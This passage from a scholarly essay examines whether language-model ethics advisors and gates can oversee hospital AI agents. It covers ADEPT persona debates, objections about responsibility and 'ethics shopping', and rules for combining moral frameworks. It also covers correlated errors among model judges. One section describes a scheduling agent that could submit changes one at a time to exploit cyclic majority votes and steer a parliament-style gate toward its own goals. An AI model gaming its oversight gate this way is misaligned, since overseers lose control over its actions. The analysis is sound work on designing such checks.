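The lottery won by four votes to two both times, so the swap changed who supported the recommended policy and why, but not the policy itself. Three of the four continuing personas switched their votes. The abstract says that all four changed their final positions, but the disability-rights advocate voted the same way both times. Support for taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another shifted the most, from two votes in the first panel to none in the second.

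The new legal adviser argued that no English legal authority supports withdrawing a ventilator solely to give it to another patient, and that doing so might breach the right to life. The nurse had wanted the flexibility to save more people, but now stressed that patients who were benefiting from ventilators should keep them. The consequentialist, who judges policies by their results, began to take into account lawsuits, trauma among staff and lost public trust.

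In the first debate, the consequentialist persona estimated that reallocation would save six to nine more people than rules that fix the allocation at the start. In the second, it estimated that choosing the lottery would reduce the number of survivors by less than 2%, or about one person at most among 58 patients. The scenario contains no survival rates that could support either estimate. Zohny describes the persona's new reasoning as "adaptively convenient".

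Zohny still counts it as a benefit that ADEPT's results depend on who takes part. An ordinary ethics committee considers a case with one set of members, and nobody learns what a different set would have said. With ADEPT, a hospital board could rerun the debate with different members and see which arguments changed which votes. Before adopting a triage rule, it might learn that a lawyer would object to withdrawing treatment, or that prognosis scores may be biased against disabled patients. In the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, Zohny calls the system a laboratory for moral reasoning rather than an oracle.

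A critic can reply that an advisor claiming to report what consequentialism implies should not change its answer depending on who else takes part in the debate. Lawsuits are real consequences, so the persona may have been right to count them once somebody brought them up. But that would mean its first verdict was incomplete, and a reader who saw only the first debate would not have known this.

Zohny's measure of success also makes the result hard to interpret. He judges ADEPT by how varied its justifications are, how easily people can trace them and how sensitive it is to the panel's membership. But ADEPT would look very sensitive even if the panel voted at random. He ran each panel only once, with the model set to allow some variation, so the same six personas might have voted differently on a second run. Repeating each debate a few dozen times would show how much of the change came from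 the new members. Zohny accepts that two debates are too few to establish typical behaviour. He also suggests that the lottery may have won twice because the underlying model leans towards solutions that look fair and uncontroversial.

How the vote changes with the panel's membership is useful information if the reader sees several panels and knows who chose them. If the hospital sees only one vote of four to two, it may mistake an effect of who was on the panel for a finding about ethics. The reader also has to check the content. Zohny found that the care ethicist had cited studies inaccurately. The legal adviser's claims may well have changed two votes, and he warns that people without legal training would need to verify them.

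### Language models in ethics consultation and research review

Hospitals have a practical reason to be interested in such tools, because even a small ethics consultation service has to recruit, fund and manage specialists. *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations* makes this point. Stroud and Sharp (2026), in *Reimagining Bioethics in the Era of AI Agents*, suggest that AI agents could summarise patients' records for ethicists, find relevant laws and policies, and draft notes. They also mention Dutta Roy's Bioethics Artificial Intelligence Advisory framework, which applies several moral frameworks to a clinical case. An ethicist could use it for a second opinion, and staff in a hospital with no ethicist could use it to support their own reasoning. Use by an ethicist looks much safer, because the ethicist already has a view and can recognise a poor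 argument.

Research ethics committees review studies before they begin. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) collects proposals for language models to screen applications for missing details, point out ethical issues and compare protocols with past decisions. Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, tested whether two OpenAI models could extract a study's aims, design, risks and benefits from Japanese research documents. This task is modest, but it could help committees weigh risks they would otherwise miss.

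Comparisons with human ethicists are still limited. In *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions* (Kusterbeck, 2024), the bioethicist Craig Klugman discusses an older algorithm that disagreed with human ethicists in about a quarter of cases. Several studies of language models use a single expert as the standard. *Putting AI to the Test* (University of Miami Miller School of Medicine) describes how five models compared with the ethicist Kenneth Goodman, and *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* compares GPT-4 with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on 20 dilemmas from his newspaper column. *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (Harvard Magazine, 2025) reports that three models often matched the physician Isaac Kohane on straightforward choices between patients but much less often on ambiguous ones.

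Those models are now old, and newer ones may well agree with the experts more often. But where ethicists disagree with one another, matching one of them is still weak evidence of good advice. In *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, Kim and Ahn (2026) ran four versions of their advisor 500 times each and had the advisor's own models, rather than people, score the results. The models rated advice from versions using several models as better justified than advice from simpler versions. Kim and Ahn call the advisor's benefit to human judgement a hypothesis.

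An advisor that only informs people has to tell them something they would otherwise miss, and two studies suggest that models often fail to do this. *PrinciplismQA* (2025), a test of medical ethics, found that most models gave technically correct information about clinical dilemmas but did not point out the conflicts between principles that an ethics consultant would flag.

*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found that models stressed autonomy when the patient was making the decision, the patient's welfare when clinicians were, and justice when a committee was. An advisor that did the same would give each reader mostly the considerations that people already expect from someone in that role. Requiring it to cover the same frameworks for every reader should help, but the emphasis could still shift.

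### A reply on the record

Klugman thinks an algorithm is probably easier to ignore than a person who has put a note in the patient's chart. This is the main obstacle to counting an advisory design as oversight. If the clinic manager can leave the report unopened, the advisor doesn't constrain how she manages the waiting list. Supporters of this position therefore have to show that the decision-maker must read and answer the report, and that others can verify that she did.

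The hospital could require the manager to reply to the advisor's report, favourable or not, before any change to the list takes effect. The design would remain advisory because the delay would come from the hospital's procedure, not from the verdict. If only objections required a reply, the advisor would have a small veto, and the manager would have a reason to describe her plans in ways that avoid objections.

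The reply also needs to explain the manager's decision, since "noted" shows only that somebody opened the file. She might write that she rang forty of the patients, found that most had no transport and booked a minibus. Or she might write that the hospital cannot provide transport before spring and that people with suspected cancer are waiting for the empty slots. A colleague can check either answer and disagree with it. The hospital could also have her record her own view before she opens the report, so that a reviewer can see whether the report changed it. If her view never changes in a year, or if she always sides with the majority of the frameworks, the replies may have become a formality.

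The existing proposals supply only parts of this. ADEPT keeps a full record of the debate, but not of what a human reader did with it. The Socratic assistant makes its user respond, but it does so in order to educate her. Research ethics committees are probably the most promising setting, because their members already have to read each application and reach a formal decision.

Even a well-designed duty to reply works only as fast as people can read. The scheduling agent can wait until morning, but when an agent must act within seconds, the duty provides no check beforehand.

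## The case that such an advisor is not oversight

A duty to reply would make the clinic manager read the advisor's verdicts, but some critics think the verdicts are not worth replying to. Some of their objections apply to every framework advisor, and others only to one that a hospital uses carelessly.

### Verdicts that nobody stands behind

The responsibility objection is that only someone who can be held responsible for a moral judgement can make one, and a model cannot be held responsible for anything. If both premises are true, the advisor's verdicts are not moral judgements, however sensible they look, so a hospital that collects five of them has still had no moral check.

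Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, imagines a man called Adam whose father is in a coma after a car accident. With further treatment, the father would probably live another ten years in poorer health. Without it, he would probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam installs an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps well. Sparrow thinks this is foolish. If Adam had relied on an app to calculate his mortgage payments, or on a mechanic to diagnose his car, a wrong answer would not have been his fault. He has no such excuse when deciding about his father, and any remorse he feels later will be about his own decision.

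Sparrow follows the philosopher Raimond Gaita in holding that a moral dilemma belongs to a particular person in a way that an arithmetic problem does not. The weight of moral advice also depends on who gives it. Words that would be banal printed on a tea towel can mean something to Adam when they come from someone who has faced the same choice about a parent. A machine has no such experience, so Sparrow thinks it can advise people only in the way a book can.

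In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) extend the argument from moral advice to claims in general. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who treats making a claim as an act of committing oneself to defend it and behave accordingly. A parrot that reliably squawks "that is red" at red things has made no such commitment. People can use the squawk as evidence, as they would a light sensor's reading, but the parrot has not told them anything. Sparrow and Flenady think the same is true of AI outputs, and that these can justify a belief or an action only if a person vouches for them.

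More recent work reaches similar conclusions. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that language models cannot bear moral responsibility because they lack intrinsic intentionality (thoughts that are about something regardless of how people interpret them) and cannot attribute actions to themselves. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) agrees that people cannot transfer accountability to machines, but criticizes writers on the subject for explaining only what language models are not.

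In a related paper, *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examine the usual reasons for building machines that reason morally, such as preventing harm and winning public trust. They find none of them good enough and call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. They argue that a machine can work where moral questions arise without being given a moral role. For example, Corti, an AI that listens to emergency calls and estimates the risk of a heart attack, informs an operator who keeps all the responsibility. By that standard, it would be fine for software to tell the clinic manager which patients have no transport, but harder to defend software that told her what a Kantian would think about it.

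Sparrow and Flenady themselves supply much of the reply to the responsibility objection. A suitable person whose peers trust her judgement may vouch for a machine after watching it work reliably over time, even without a full explanation of how it works. The hospital's ethicist could follow the advisor for a year and then sign a statement of which cases it handles well. It also isn't obvious that a check has to be a judgement in Brandom's sense. An advisor that reliably flagged unfair waiting lists would be useful even if it made no judgements of that kind. But its reliability is hard to establish, because the ethicist can compare the advisor only with people's moral judgements, including her own.

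The objection therefore applies to every framework advisor that has no person behind it, whether it advises or blocks. Such an advisor cannot answer for its judgement, which is one of the five conditions of oversight, but the hospital may be able to meet that condition by other means. The objection is a weak argument against using the advisor for advice. Much of what an advisory design offers is explanation of frameworks such as expected utility or virtue ethics, and Sparrow grants that such an explanation can help someone think and that its value does not depend on who gives it.

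### Responsibility that goes missing

People may stop acting as if they are responsible even though they still are. Radanliev (2026) argues in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* that this displacement of responsibility, rather than the autonomy of machines, is the real source of ethical risk. His premises are that the people who design a system and give it authority remain responsible, and that delegating authority makes their responsibility harder to see. An advisor that seems to have moral authority could then weaken the human oversight it was meant to support.

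Radanliev argues from old stories and machines, including Talos, the artificial guardian of Greek myth, and the Golem, a protector in Jewish folklore that people could override. These examples show that the worry is old, but they are not evidence of how a clinic manager would behave.

The experimental evidence is mixed. In the drone experiment *Don't blame me*, 274 people each watched ten simulated flights run into trouble. An AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving them six, four, two or one to choose from. The last flight crashed whatever they did. People with one option felt less responsible than the others, but there was no significant difference among those with two, four and six. People with one option also did not hold the developer more responsible.

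If this finding carries over to the hospital, a gate that blocked the reordering should not weaken the manager's sense of responsibility if she could still choose between a minibus and reminder calls, but it might if it left her only one option. However, the participants had little or no experience with drones and nothing at stake, and a person can feel responsible without taking care.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) compared human-AI teams with all-human teams doing identical tasks, and found that onlookers placed more of the responsibility on the human when the teammate was an AI. The proposed explanation is that people doubt the AI has any real autonomy.

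Advice can serve as an excuse. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), participants could give up some of their own money to punish real decision-makers. They punished selfish behaviour less if the decision-maker had received selfish advice, and more if the decision-maker had ignored advice to be generous. Punishment did not differ between AI and human advice. A favourable verdict from an AI ethics advisor might therefore protect a manager from blame, but so might a favourable letter from an ethics committee.

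Naming a responsible person would be a remedy only if institutional rules gave that person the means to check the advisor's verdicts. Otherwise, a manager would be a scapegoat for verdicts she cannot check. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites UNESCO's recommendation that responsibility for AI-assisted decisions must always be traceable to people, but adds that nobody fully controls what a language model will produce in a particular case.

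Both designs risk displacing responsibility, but the risk is avoidable. People may disclaim responsibility because a gate leaves them no real choice, or because they can point to an approval in a report. Sparrow and Flenady note that an AI that only lists military targets is no less troubling than one that attacks them, if soldiers routinely attack whatever is on the list. Likewise, an AI that only reports to a manager would be no less troubling than one that makes the decisions, if the manager follows every report without thinking.

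### Picking the verdict that approves

Suppose the clinic manager wants the appointment slots filled before the quarterly figures are due. The advisor's report contains a utilitarian approval, a conditional contractarian approval and three objections. She writes in the minutes: "An ethics review found that the change would benefit patients overall." She files the full report as proof of review and reorders the list. A month later, the finance office wants to close her Saturday clinic, which helps few patients at great cost. The utilitarian verdict now supports closing it, so she quotes the contractualist verdict, which favors keeping it open for those patients. She quotes the report accurately both times, but she chooses the framework that supports what she has already decided to do.

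Floridi (2019), in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, describes "digital ethics shopping", which means choosing or mixing ethical principles to justify existing behaviour instead of changing the behaviour to meet a public standard. He was worried about organisations choosing among codes of AI ethics, of which more than 70 had appeared in two years. Floridi thinks much of the variety among those codes is only in the wording. But moral frameworks disagree about actual cases, which probably makes shopping among them easier, and an advisor that reports several frameworks presents them all in one document.

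Floridi also warns of "ethics bluewashing", superficial measures that make an organisation look more ethical than it is, and his examples include advisory groups with no power. Leib and colleagues' findings suggest why framework shopping might benefit the person who does it. A hospital board might be more lenient with the manager if it saw only the utilitarian approval. If it saw the three objections, it might be harsher than if she had asked for no advice.

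The argument against the advisor is that, with enough frameworks, at least one will approve almost anything, so the advisor does not work as a check. If each of five frameworks wrongly approved one bad proposal in five, and their errors were independent, about 67% of bad proposals would pass at least one framework (1 − 0.8⁵). The real figure would be lower if the frameworks tend to make the same mistakes. Some proposals, such as deleting patients' records to hide the missed appointments, would presumably fail under all five, so the advisor could expose the worst plans even when a user is looking for a framework that approves.

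A good reply is that the hospital can decide in advance how to act when the frameworks disagree. For example, it might send any proposal with objections from two frameworks to a committee that includes patients, whatever the other frameworks conclude. The manager could still quote the utilitarian verdict, but her proposal would go to the committee anyway. This is close to Floridi's own remedy, clear and publicly accepted standards. The hospital could still shop for frameworks and a rule that suited it, but only once, before it knew which proposals the rule would favour. It would also need to keep every version of a proposal, or the manager could reword hers until it passed.

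With such a rule, framework shopping is mainly a problem for advisory designs that leave the response to the reader. A gate avoids the problem only if the people it restrains cannot choose its standards. Watson and colleagues' superego agent lets users choose most of its constitutions, so they could shop among those too, but they could not avoid its fixed minimum standards. Better records alone won't solve the problem, because the manager filed the complete report and anyone who opened it could have read the objections.

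### From a general norm to a waiting list

The philosopher Luca Rivelli argues in *The Ethical No-Free-Lunch Principle* (2025) that no machine can get its ethics from data alone, because people have to make ethical choices at several stages.

One objection is David Hume's point that facts alone do not tell us what we ought to do. A model trained on moral philosophy learns what people have written, including rival theories, but the texts do not establish which theory to follow. This problem matters less for an advisor that lists each framework's verdict side by side than for a gate, whose designers have to decide how to weigh the verdicts.

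Another argument draws on the "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning, which show that every learning method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Designers therefore have to build in assumptions that suit the problem at hand. Rivelli gives the example of a hospital model that labels patients high or low risk. If the hospital requires a score of at least 0.80 for "high risk", it avoids false alarms and saves money but misses more early, subtle cases. Someone has to make the same kind of choice wherever a framework advisor turns a score into an objection.

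The last ground, which Rivelli calls the "ought-is gap", bears most directly on oversight. Even with the right norm, somebody has to decide what it requires in the case at hand. For example, if the norm is that a service should not ration care by a burden people cannot avoid, somebody has to decide whether it protects a patient who could have asked a neighbour for a lift but was too embarrassed, and whether the clinic has done enough if it offers a bus voucher. These are ethical choices. The advisor may make them in passing, and the manager may never notice. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give an example of what can go wrong even when the rule against drunk driving and the measurement are both sound. A woman who has been drinking tries to escape domestic violence, but the breathalyser in her car stops it from starting.

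Rivelli concludes that applying norms takes trial and correction, and the involvement of the people affected, who have moral claims of their own. He admits that this argument is weaker than his other two and applies mainly to current machines. Machines that learn continuously from their surroundings might partly close the gap. He falls back on the claim that ethics is for humans, so the people with a stake must be human. But that shows only that somebody has to listen to the people affected, such as patients, which an AI advisor could do by phone. It doesn't show that a human has to make the judgement. His other two arguments also leave room for automated checking, since people can choose the standards and let a machine apply them.

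Rivelli's proposal, *AIMED* (2025), allows AI to help discover options but not to justify them. Experts supply the guiding norm, and a language model drafts several step-by-step proposals. A separate committee then chooses among them without the model and records its own reasons. Rivelli accepts that such a committee might just approve what the model wrote and so "launder" its authority. He replies that competing options force members to compare them, that flaws are easier to spot in a step-by-step procedure, and that members must defend their choice without appealing to the model.

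The first of these safeguards looks doubtful after the waiting-list case, because the manager exploited competing verdicts. The duty to write independent reasons, which resembles the manager's duty to reply, is more promising. Rivelli would let fixed algorithms control important processes once people had vetted them, so a gate with explicit rules, such as Jahn and colleagues' GRACE, might qualify. His argument counts against a gate that relies on a language model's fresh judgement in each case and against a manager who treats the advisor's verdict as her reason, but not against a manager who uses the report to find considerations she had missed.

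### Where the three positions part

Supporters of a veto, supporters of advice and sceptics could agree on much of this and still disagree about framework advisors. Their remaining disputes are partly conceptual and partly factual:

- Must a checker be able to answer for its own judgement, or is it enough that a person vouches for it? A veto counts as oversight only if vouching is enough.
- Does a rule for combining verdicts amount to choosing a moral theory? If it does, a gate imposes that theory on people who reject it.
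- Do several frameworks catch bad proposals that one would miss, or do they mostly provide more ways to approve them?
- Can an advisor set out several moral views without steering the reader towards one of them? The case for advice assumes that it can.
- Does ethical advice change decisions when the adviser has no power to block them?
- Can models reason faithfully within a framework, and do they have the moral sensitivity to notice something like the missing transport?
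- Do good results on invented cases predict that an advisor will catch harmful actions in real work without too many false alarms? A veto depends on this most.
- Do people think harder after reading such a report, or do they defer to it or use it as an excuse?
- Can an institution find someone with enough knowledge and power to answer fairly for the advisor's mistakes?

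## What several frameworks add and how their verdicts combine

In the waiting-list case, the advisor reported objections under three frameworks, approval under the utilitarian one and conditional approval under the contractarian one. A gate has to turn these verdicts into a yes or a no. More facts about the patients' transport would not settle the matter, because the uncertainty is moral.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, use a dinner order to show that the same moral beliefs can lead to different choices, depending on the method for handling uncertainty. Kira can have pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. She gives 40% credence (her degree of belief) to a utilitarianism that counts only human welfare, 30% to one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to a rule against ever eating pork. If she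 follows the theory she finds most likely, she orders the pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible given her credences. If she also considers how much is at stake under each theory, she probably orders the curry.

### Counting verdicts

The simplest method is to report the verdicts without combining them. This leaves the choice to the clinic manager, who can pick whichever framework supports the decision they already prefer. *MET* (2026), a method for moral reasoning in several languages, leaves the choice to the model instead. Its prompt offers options such as committing to one framework, comparing several without reducing them to one measure, maximising expected value, and choosing the least harmful outcome. A model that chooses its method case by case could also pick one to fit a verdict it has already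 reached.

A hospital that fears harm more than delay might block an action if any framework objects. Under this rule, adding a framework can only add objections, and a single framework that objects to nearly everything can block nearly every action. The rule also needs a default for when every option is blocked, since a utilitarian could object even to leaving the list alone because slots go unused while people wait. In practice the list would stay as it is, but only because nobody submitted "do nothing" for review.

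A majority vote avoids the deadlock and rejects the reordering by three to two. But the result depends on which frameworks the designers include. If they add two more versions of utilitarianism that both support the reordering, it passes by four to three, although nobody has learned anything new about ethics or the patients.

Newberry and Ord describe a similar problem for people who follow their favourite theory. Suppose someone is 90% sure that some form of utilitarianism is true and gives 10% to egoism, the view that people should do what is best for themselves. If she divides her 90% equally among ten versions of utilitarianism, each gets 9%. Egoism is then her favourite theory, and following it may require her to do something she is 90% sure is wrong.

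The remedy is to add up credence instead of counting theories, because splitting a theory doesn't change its total credence. But somebody has to supply the credences, and even equal ones can favor one kind of theory. If five frameworks get 20% each, theories based on agreement get 40%, because Scanlon's and Gauthier's count separately.

### Weighing verdicts by what is at stake

A majority vote also treats a mild objection and a grave one alike. Expected choiceworthiness takes the difference into account. It multiplies the value of an action under each theory by the credence in that theory, and adds up the results:

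EC(A) = C(T₁) × V₁(A) + C(T₂) × V₂(A) + … + C(Tₙ) × Vₙ(A)

Here C(T₁) is the decision-maker's credence in the first theory, and V₁(A) is the value of action A under that theory. The decision-maker chooses the action with the highest total. This rule follows the standard treatment of uncertain facts, which weights each outcome by its probability. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend the approach in their book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020).

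Suppose the hospital gives 60% credence to utilitarianism and 40% to Kantian ethics, and scores leaving the list alone as 0. Reordering it scores +10 under utilitarianism and −10 under Kantian ethics. The total is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = +2, so the hospital reorders the list. If the violation of duty counts for −20 instead, the total is −2 and the list stays as it is. But neither theory contains a rate for converting violations of duty into units of welfare, and no method of setting one is widely accepted. A combining rule therefore doesn't have to pick one moral theory, but its verdict can depend on an exchange rate that none of the theories supplies.

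One proposed solution rescales each theory's scores to have the same spread, usually by dividing them by their standard deviation. But if a gate's only options are to proceed or to stop, rescaling across those two makes the gap between them equally large for every theory, however much is at stake. With equal credences, the formula then gives the same answer as a majority vote. Designers can avoid this by rescaling over a broad range of typical actions, but they have to choose the range.

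A theory with extreme stakes can also dominate the combined verdict, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. Newberry and Ord imagine a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person. Suppose the hospital gives this theory 1% credence and is considering a minibus for the stranded patients. Killing a hundred insects on the windscreen would then count as much as one human death, and the hospital might have to abandon the minibus because of a theory it is 99% sure is false.

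Extreme scores can also dominate an ordinary average. In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had language models score 42,501 dilemmas from an internet forum between 0 and 1 under five moral theories. They then added a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random. When they averaged the scores, the combined verdicts agreed more with the fake model than with any real one, presumably because the real models mostly gave scores near the middle of the scale. A method that estimated each model's reliability largely removed the effect. The outlier in this study was a model, but a theory could pull an average in the same way if, for example, a Kantian evaluator scored every breach of duty as 0.

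Combining moral preferences can even override one that everyone shares. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that a broad class of methods for combining them violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires that an option everyone prefers to another rank above it. The paper compares this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled.

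### A test with three trained models

Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, tried out expected choiceworthiness with three copies of a small language model, one trained on examples about utilitarianism, one on deontology and one on virtue. They gave the theories equal credence, citing a survey in which philosophers divided almost evenly among consequentialism (32%), deontology (31%) and virtue ethics (37%).

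The researchers then tested the models on short everyday moral judgements that were not in their training data. The utilitarian model was right 76.5% of the time, the deontological model 71.5% and the virtue model 77.1%. The three combined were right 82.3% of the time.

This is a gain, but "right" here means agreeing with common sense, which a moral theory should be able to correct. The training examples also followed the theories only loosely. Crowdworkers wrote them, and the ratings in the utilitarian ones covered the well-being of the person described instead of everyone affected. A model trained this way might judge the waiting list by how one patient fares.

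Three doctoral students in philosophy also reviewed the system and accepted 14 of its 16 verdicts on pairs of actions, compared with 13 of 16 for Delphi, a model trained on everyday moral judgements. But all three thought neither system would help an expert, and two thought neither would help anyone else, because neither gave reasons. The researchers did not test dilemmas, where a combining rule matters most.

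### Bargaining in a moral parliament

The moral parliament replaces the sum with a negotiation. Nick Bostrom outlined the idea in 2009. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a forum post that reprints his outline, calls the idea under-specified. Newberry and Ord later filled in some details.

Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates bargain, trade votes and propose new options, and then each casts one vote. Under proportional chances voting, an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. A group with 60 of the 100 seats would lose 40% of the time if it ignored everyone else, so it has a reason to look for a compromise. In the waiting-list case, the delegates might agree to offer every patient a lift and move only those who decline it.

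A moral parliament doesn't need a common scale for comparing the stakes under different theories. A theory gets no extra seats for implying that every decision is momentous, and splitting it into ten versions doesn't change its total number of seats. Newberry and Ord also argue that expected choiceworthiness tends to favour extreme options, even when a compromise would be fairly good under every theory.

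A lottery can, however, select an option that almost everyone rejects. Newberry and Ord therefore suggest that the delegates should bargain as if a lottery would decide, but that the option with the most votes should then win. This works for imaginary delegates because a philosopher can stipulate that they don't know the real rule, but a language model may have been trained on the paper and so know that there is no lottery. Ouwerx and colleagues also want their AI delegates to believe in the lottery, but their scoring rule is actually expected choiceworthiness.

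A parliament can also contradict itself from one decision to the next. Suppose three theories have a third of the delegates each. From best to worst, the first theory ranks three scheduling policies A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A scheduling agent that submitted one change at a time could get each change approved and end up where it started, or stop at whichever policy best served its goals. Considering all the decisions together would prevent this, but Newberry and Ord accept that doing so would soon become intractable.

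Sometimes the hospital doesn't have to follow only one framework. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss splitting charitable donations in proportion to one's credence in the theories that recommend each charity. The hospital could similarly fill some appointment slots from the waiting list and keep the rest for patients who have missed appointments. A gate that can only allow or block a proposal rules out both splitting and bargaining.

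### Ten thousand proposed actions

The rules also differ in how many unacceptable actions they let through. Suppose a hospital's agents propose 10,000 actions in a year, and 100 of them are unacceptable. Each of five frameworks objects to 60% of the unacceptable actions and 10% of the acceptable ones. One framework alone would stop 60 unacceptable actions and 990 acceptable ones.

If the five frameworks err independently, the chance that all of them miss a bad action is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Blocking an action when any framework objects therefore catches 99 bad actions. But the chance that none of them objects to a good action is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so this rule also stops 4,054 acceptable actions. Requiring at least three objections reduces that number to 85 but catches only 68 bad actions.

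If the errors are identical, the five frameworks perform exactly like one under any of these rules, with 60 caught and 990 false alarms.

The last column of the table covers a case between these extremes. All five frameworks miss the same 30 bad actions because the description leaves out a fact, such as the lack of transport. Each framework still catches 60 bad actions overall, and their other errors are independent.

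| Rule | Bad actions caught, independent errors | Good actions stopped, independent errors | Bad actions caught, shared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One framework alone | 60 | 990 | 60 |
| Any objection | 99 | 4,054 | 70 |
| Two of five object | 91 | 806 | 70 |
| Three of five object | 68 | 85 | 68 |

With the shared gap, the frameworks can catch at most 70 bad actions, however many frameworks there are. The any-objection rule loses most of its advantage but still stops 4,054 good actions. Results for a majority of five hardly change, but adding more frameworks no longer helps much. With 101 frameworks, a majority would catch about 98 bad actions if all errors were independent, but only 70 with the gap.

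The two-of-five rule looks reasonable for sending proposals to a committee. The committee would see about 17 proposals a week, which is manageable. Only about one in ten would be a real problem, though, so members may stop reading carefully.

The example wrongly treats every objection to an acceptable action as an error. Frameworks also disagree on principle. A utilitarian approval of the reordering and a Kantian objection to it may both be faithful applications of their frameworks. Making the models more accurate or averaging over a larger panel would not remove such disagreements.

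The hope that more voters bring more accuracy comes from the Condorcet jury theorem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies the theorem to panels of AI judges. If each voter is right more often than not and votes independently, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. But jurors all answer the same question, such as whether the defendant did it, while a utilitarian and a contractualist ask different ones. A contractualist's attention to the worst-off patient is useful even if the contractualist loses the vote.

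### Five verdicts from one model

The easiest way to build a framework advisor is to have one language model write every verdict, as in ADEPT, where a single model played all the personas. The verdicts then depend on the same description, the same training and the same tendencies to notice or overlook facts. A model that overlooks the bus routes when it reasons as a Kantian will probably overlook them as a contractualist too. If it writes all five verdicts in one answer, the earlier ones may also influence the later ones.

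Yuan and colleagues asked for all five theories in one prompt and measured how closely the combined scores moved together. The correlation ranged from 0.55 for deontology and utilitarianism to 0.83 for justice and virtue, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement in direction. Some of this correlation is legitimate because most theories condemn the same cruelties, so these figures cannot show how many errors the verdicts share.

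Fact-checking has right answers, which makes shared errors easier to measure. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had GPT-5.5 judge whether the same evidence supported a claim in three roles, as a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert. Their errors correlated at 0.52 for the sceptic and advocate, 0.65 for the sceptic and expert, and 0.86 for the advocate and expert. The sceptic was more independent on some of the harder tests, but the other two outvoted it whenever they made the same mistake. Rewriting the prompts didn't help much, as 49 of 120 test items stayed wrong under all eight versions.

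Kohli uses a standard formula to convert such correlations into a number of independent votes: n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. By this formula, Ji's three roles are worth about 1.3 independent votes, and five frameworks with equally correlated errors would be worth about 1.4. The formula measures lost information and does not predict how often a majority will be right.

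Other studies suggest that new prompts add little. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, created ten judges by giving five small models two styles of prompt each. On their main test, judges with different prompt styles shared as many errors as judges with the same style, and the ten together were worth about 3.5 independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, found that 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6.

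The evidence for using models from different companies as a remedy is mixed. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so using a different family did help. But when Kohli tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, they were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. By a rougher estimate, ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4 and 5.8 independent votes on the same kind of task.

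More capable models may share even more of their remaining errors. Hossain and colleagues tested three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but together they were worth only 1.4 independent votes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models had more correlated errors. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), an auditor from another model family shared no fewer errors with the judge it was meant to correct.

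Hossain and colleagues got more independence by mixing strong and weak models. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the panel's equivalent number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest models alone, so adding more independent judges doesn't help if they are often wrong.

Separate training may work better than separate prompts. If Takeshita and colleagues' three models had erred independently, a majority vote would have been right about 84.5% of the time. The actual combination reached 82.3%. The comparison is rough because the combination used graded scores instead of votes, but it suggests that these models shared fewer errors than Ji's roles did.

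Having one model play several roles can still help it find things it would otherwise miss. In *Social Chain of Thought* (Coburn, Sanner and Silver, 2026), a model acted as five medical specialists who discussed a case and listed possible diagnoses. With every model except the smallest, the panel found 4 to 12 percentage points more of the correct diagnoses than the model did alone. A single specialist going through the same steps found fewer than the panel. On the easiest cases, though, the panel's lists contained a larger share of wrong diagnoses.

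A good suggestion from one specialist can stay on such a list even if the others missed it at first, whereas in a majority vote it may lose. This is a better argument for using several frameworks to collect considerations for a person to read than for counting their verdicts to decide whether an action goes ahead. But Coburn and colleagues' specialists were all given the patient's symptoms. As Ji points out, judges who share the same evidence cannot make up for a missing source by discussing what they have. For the waiting list, a second model that could read the patients' messages to the clinic would probably help more than a sixth framework.

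## Whether a survey of moral views can be neutral

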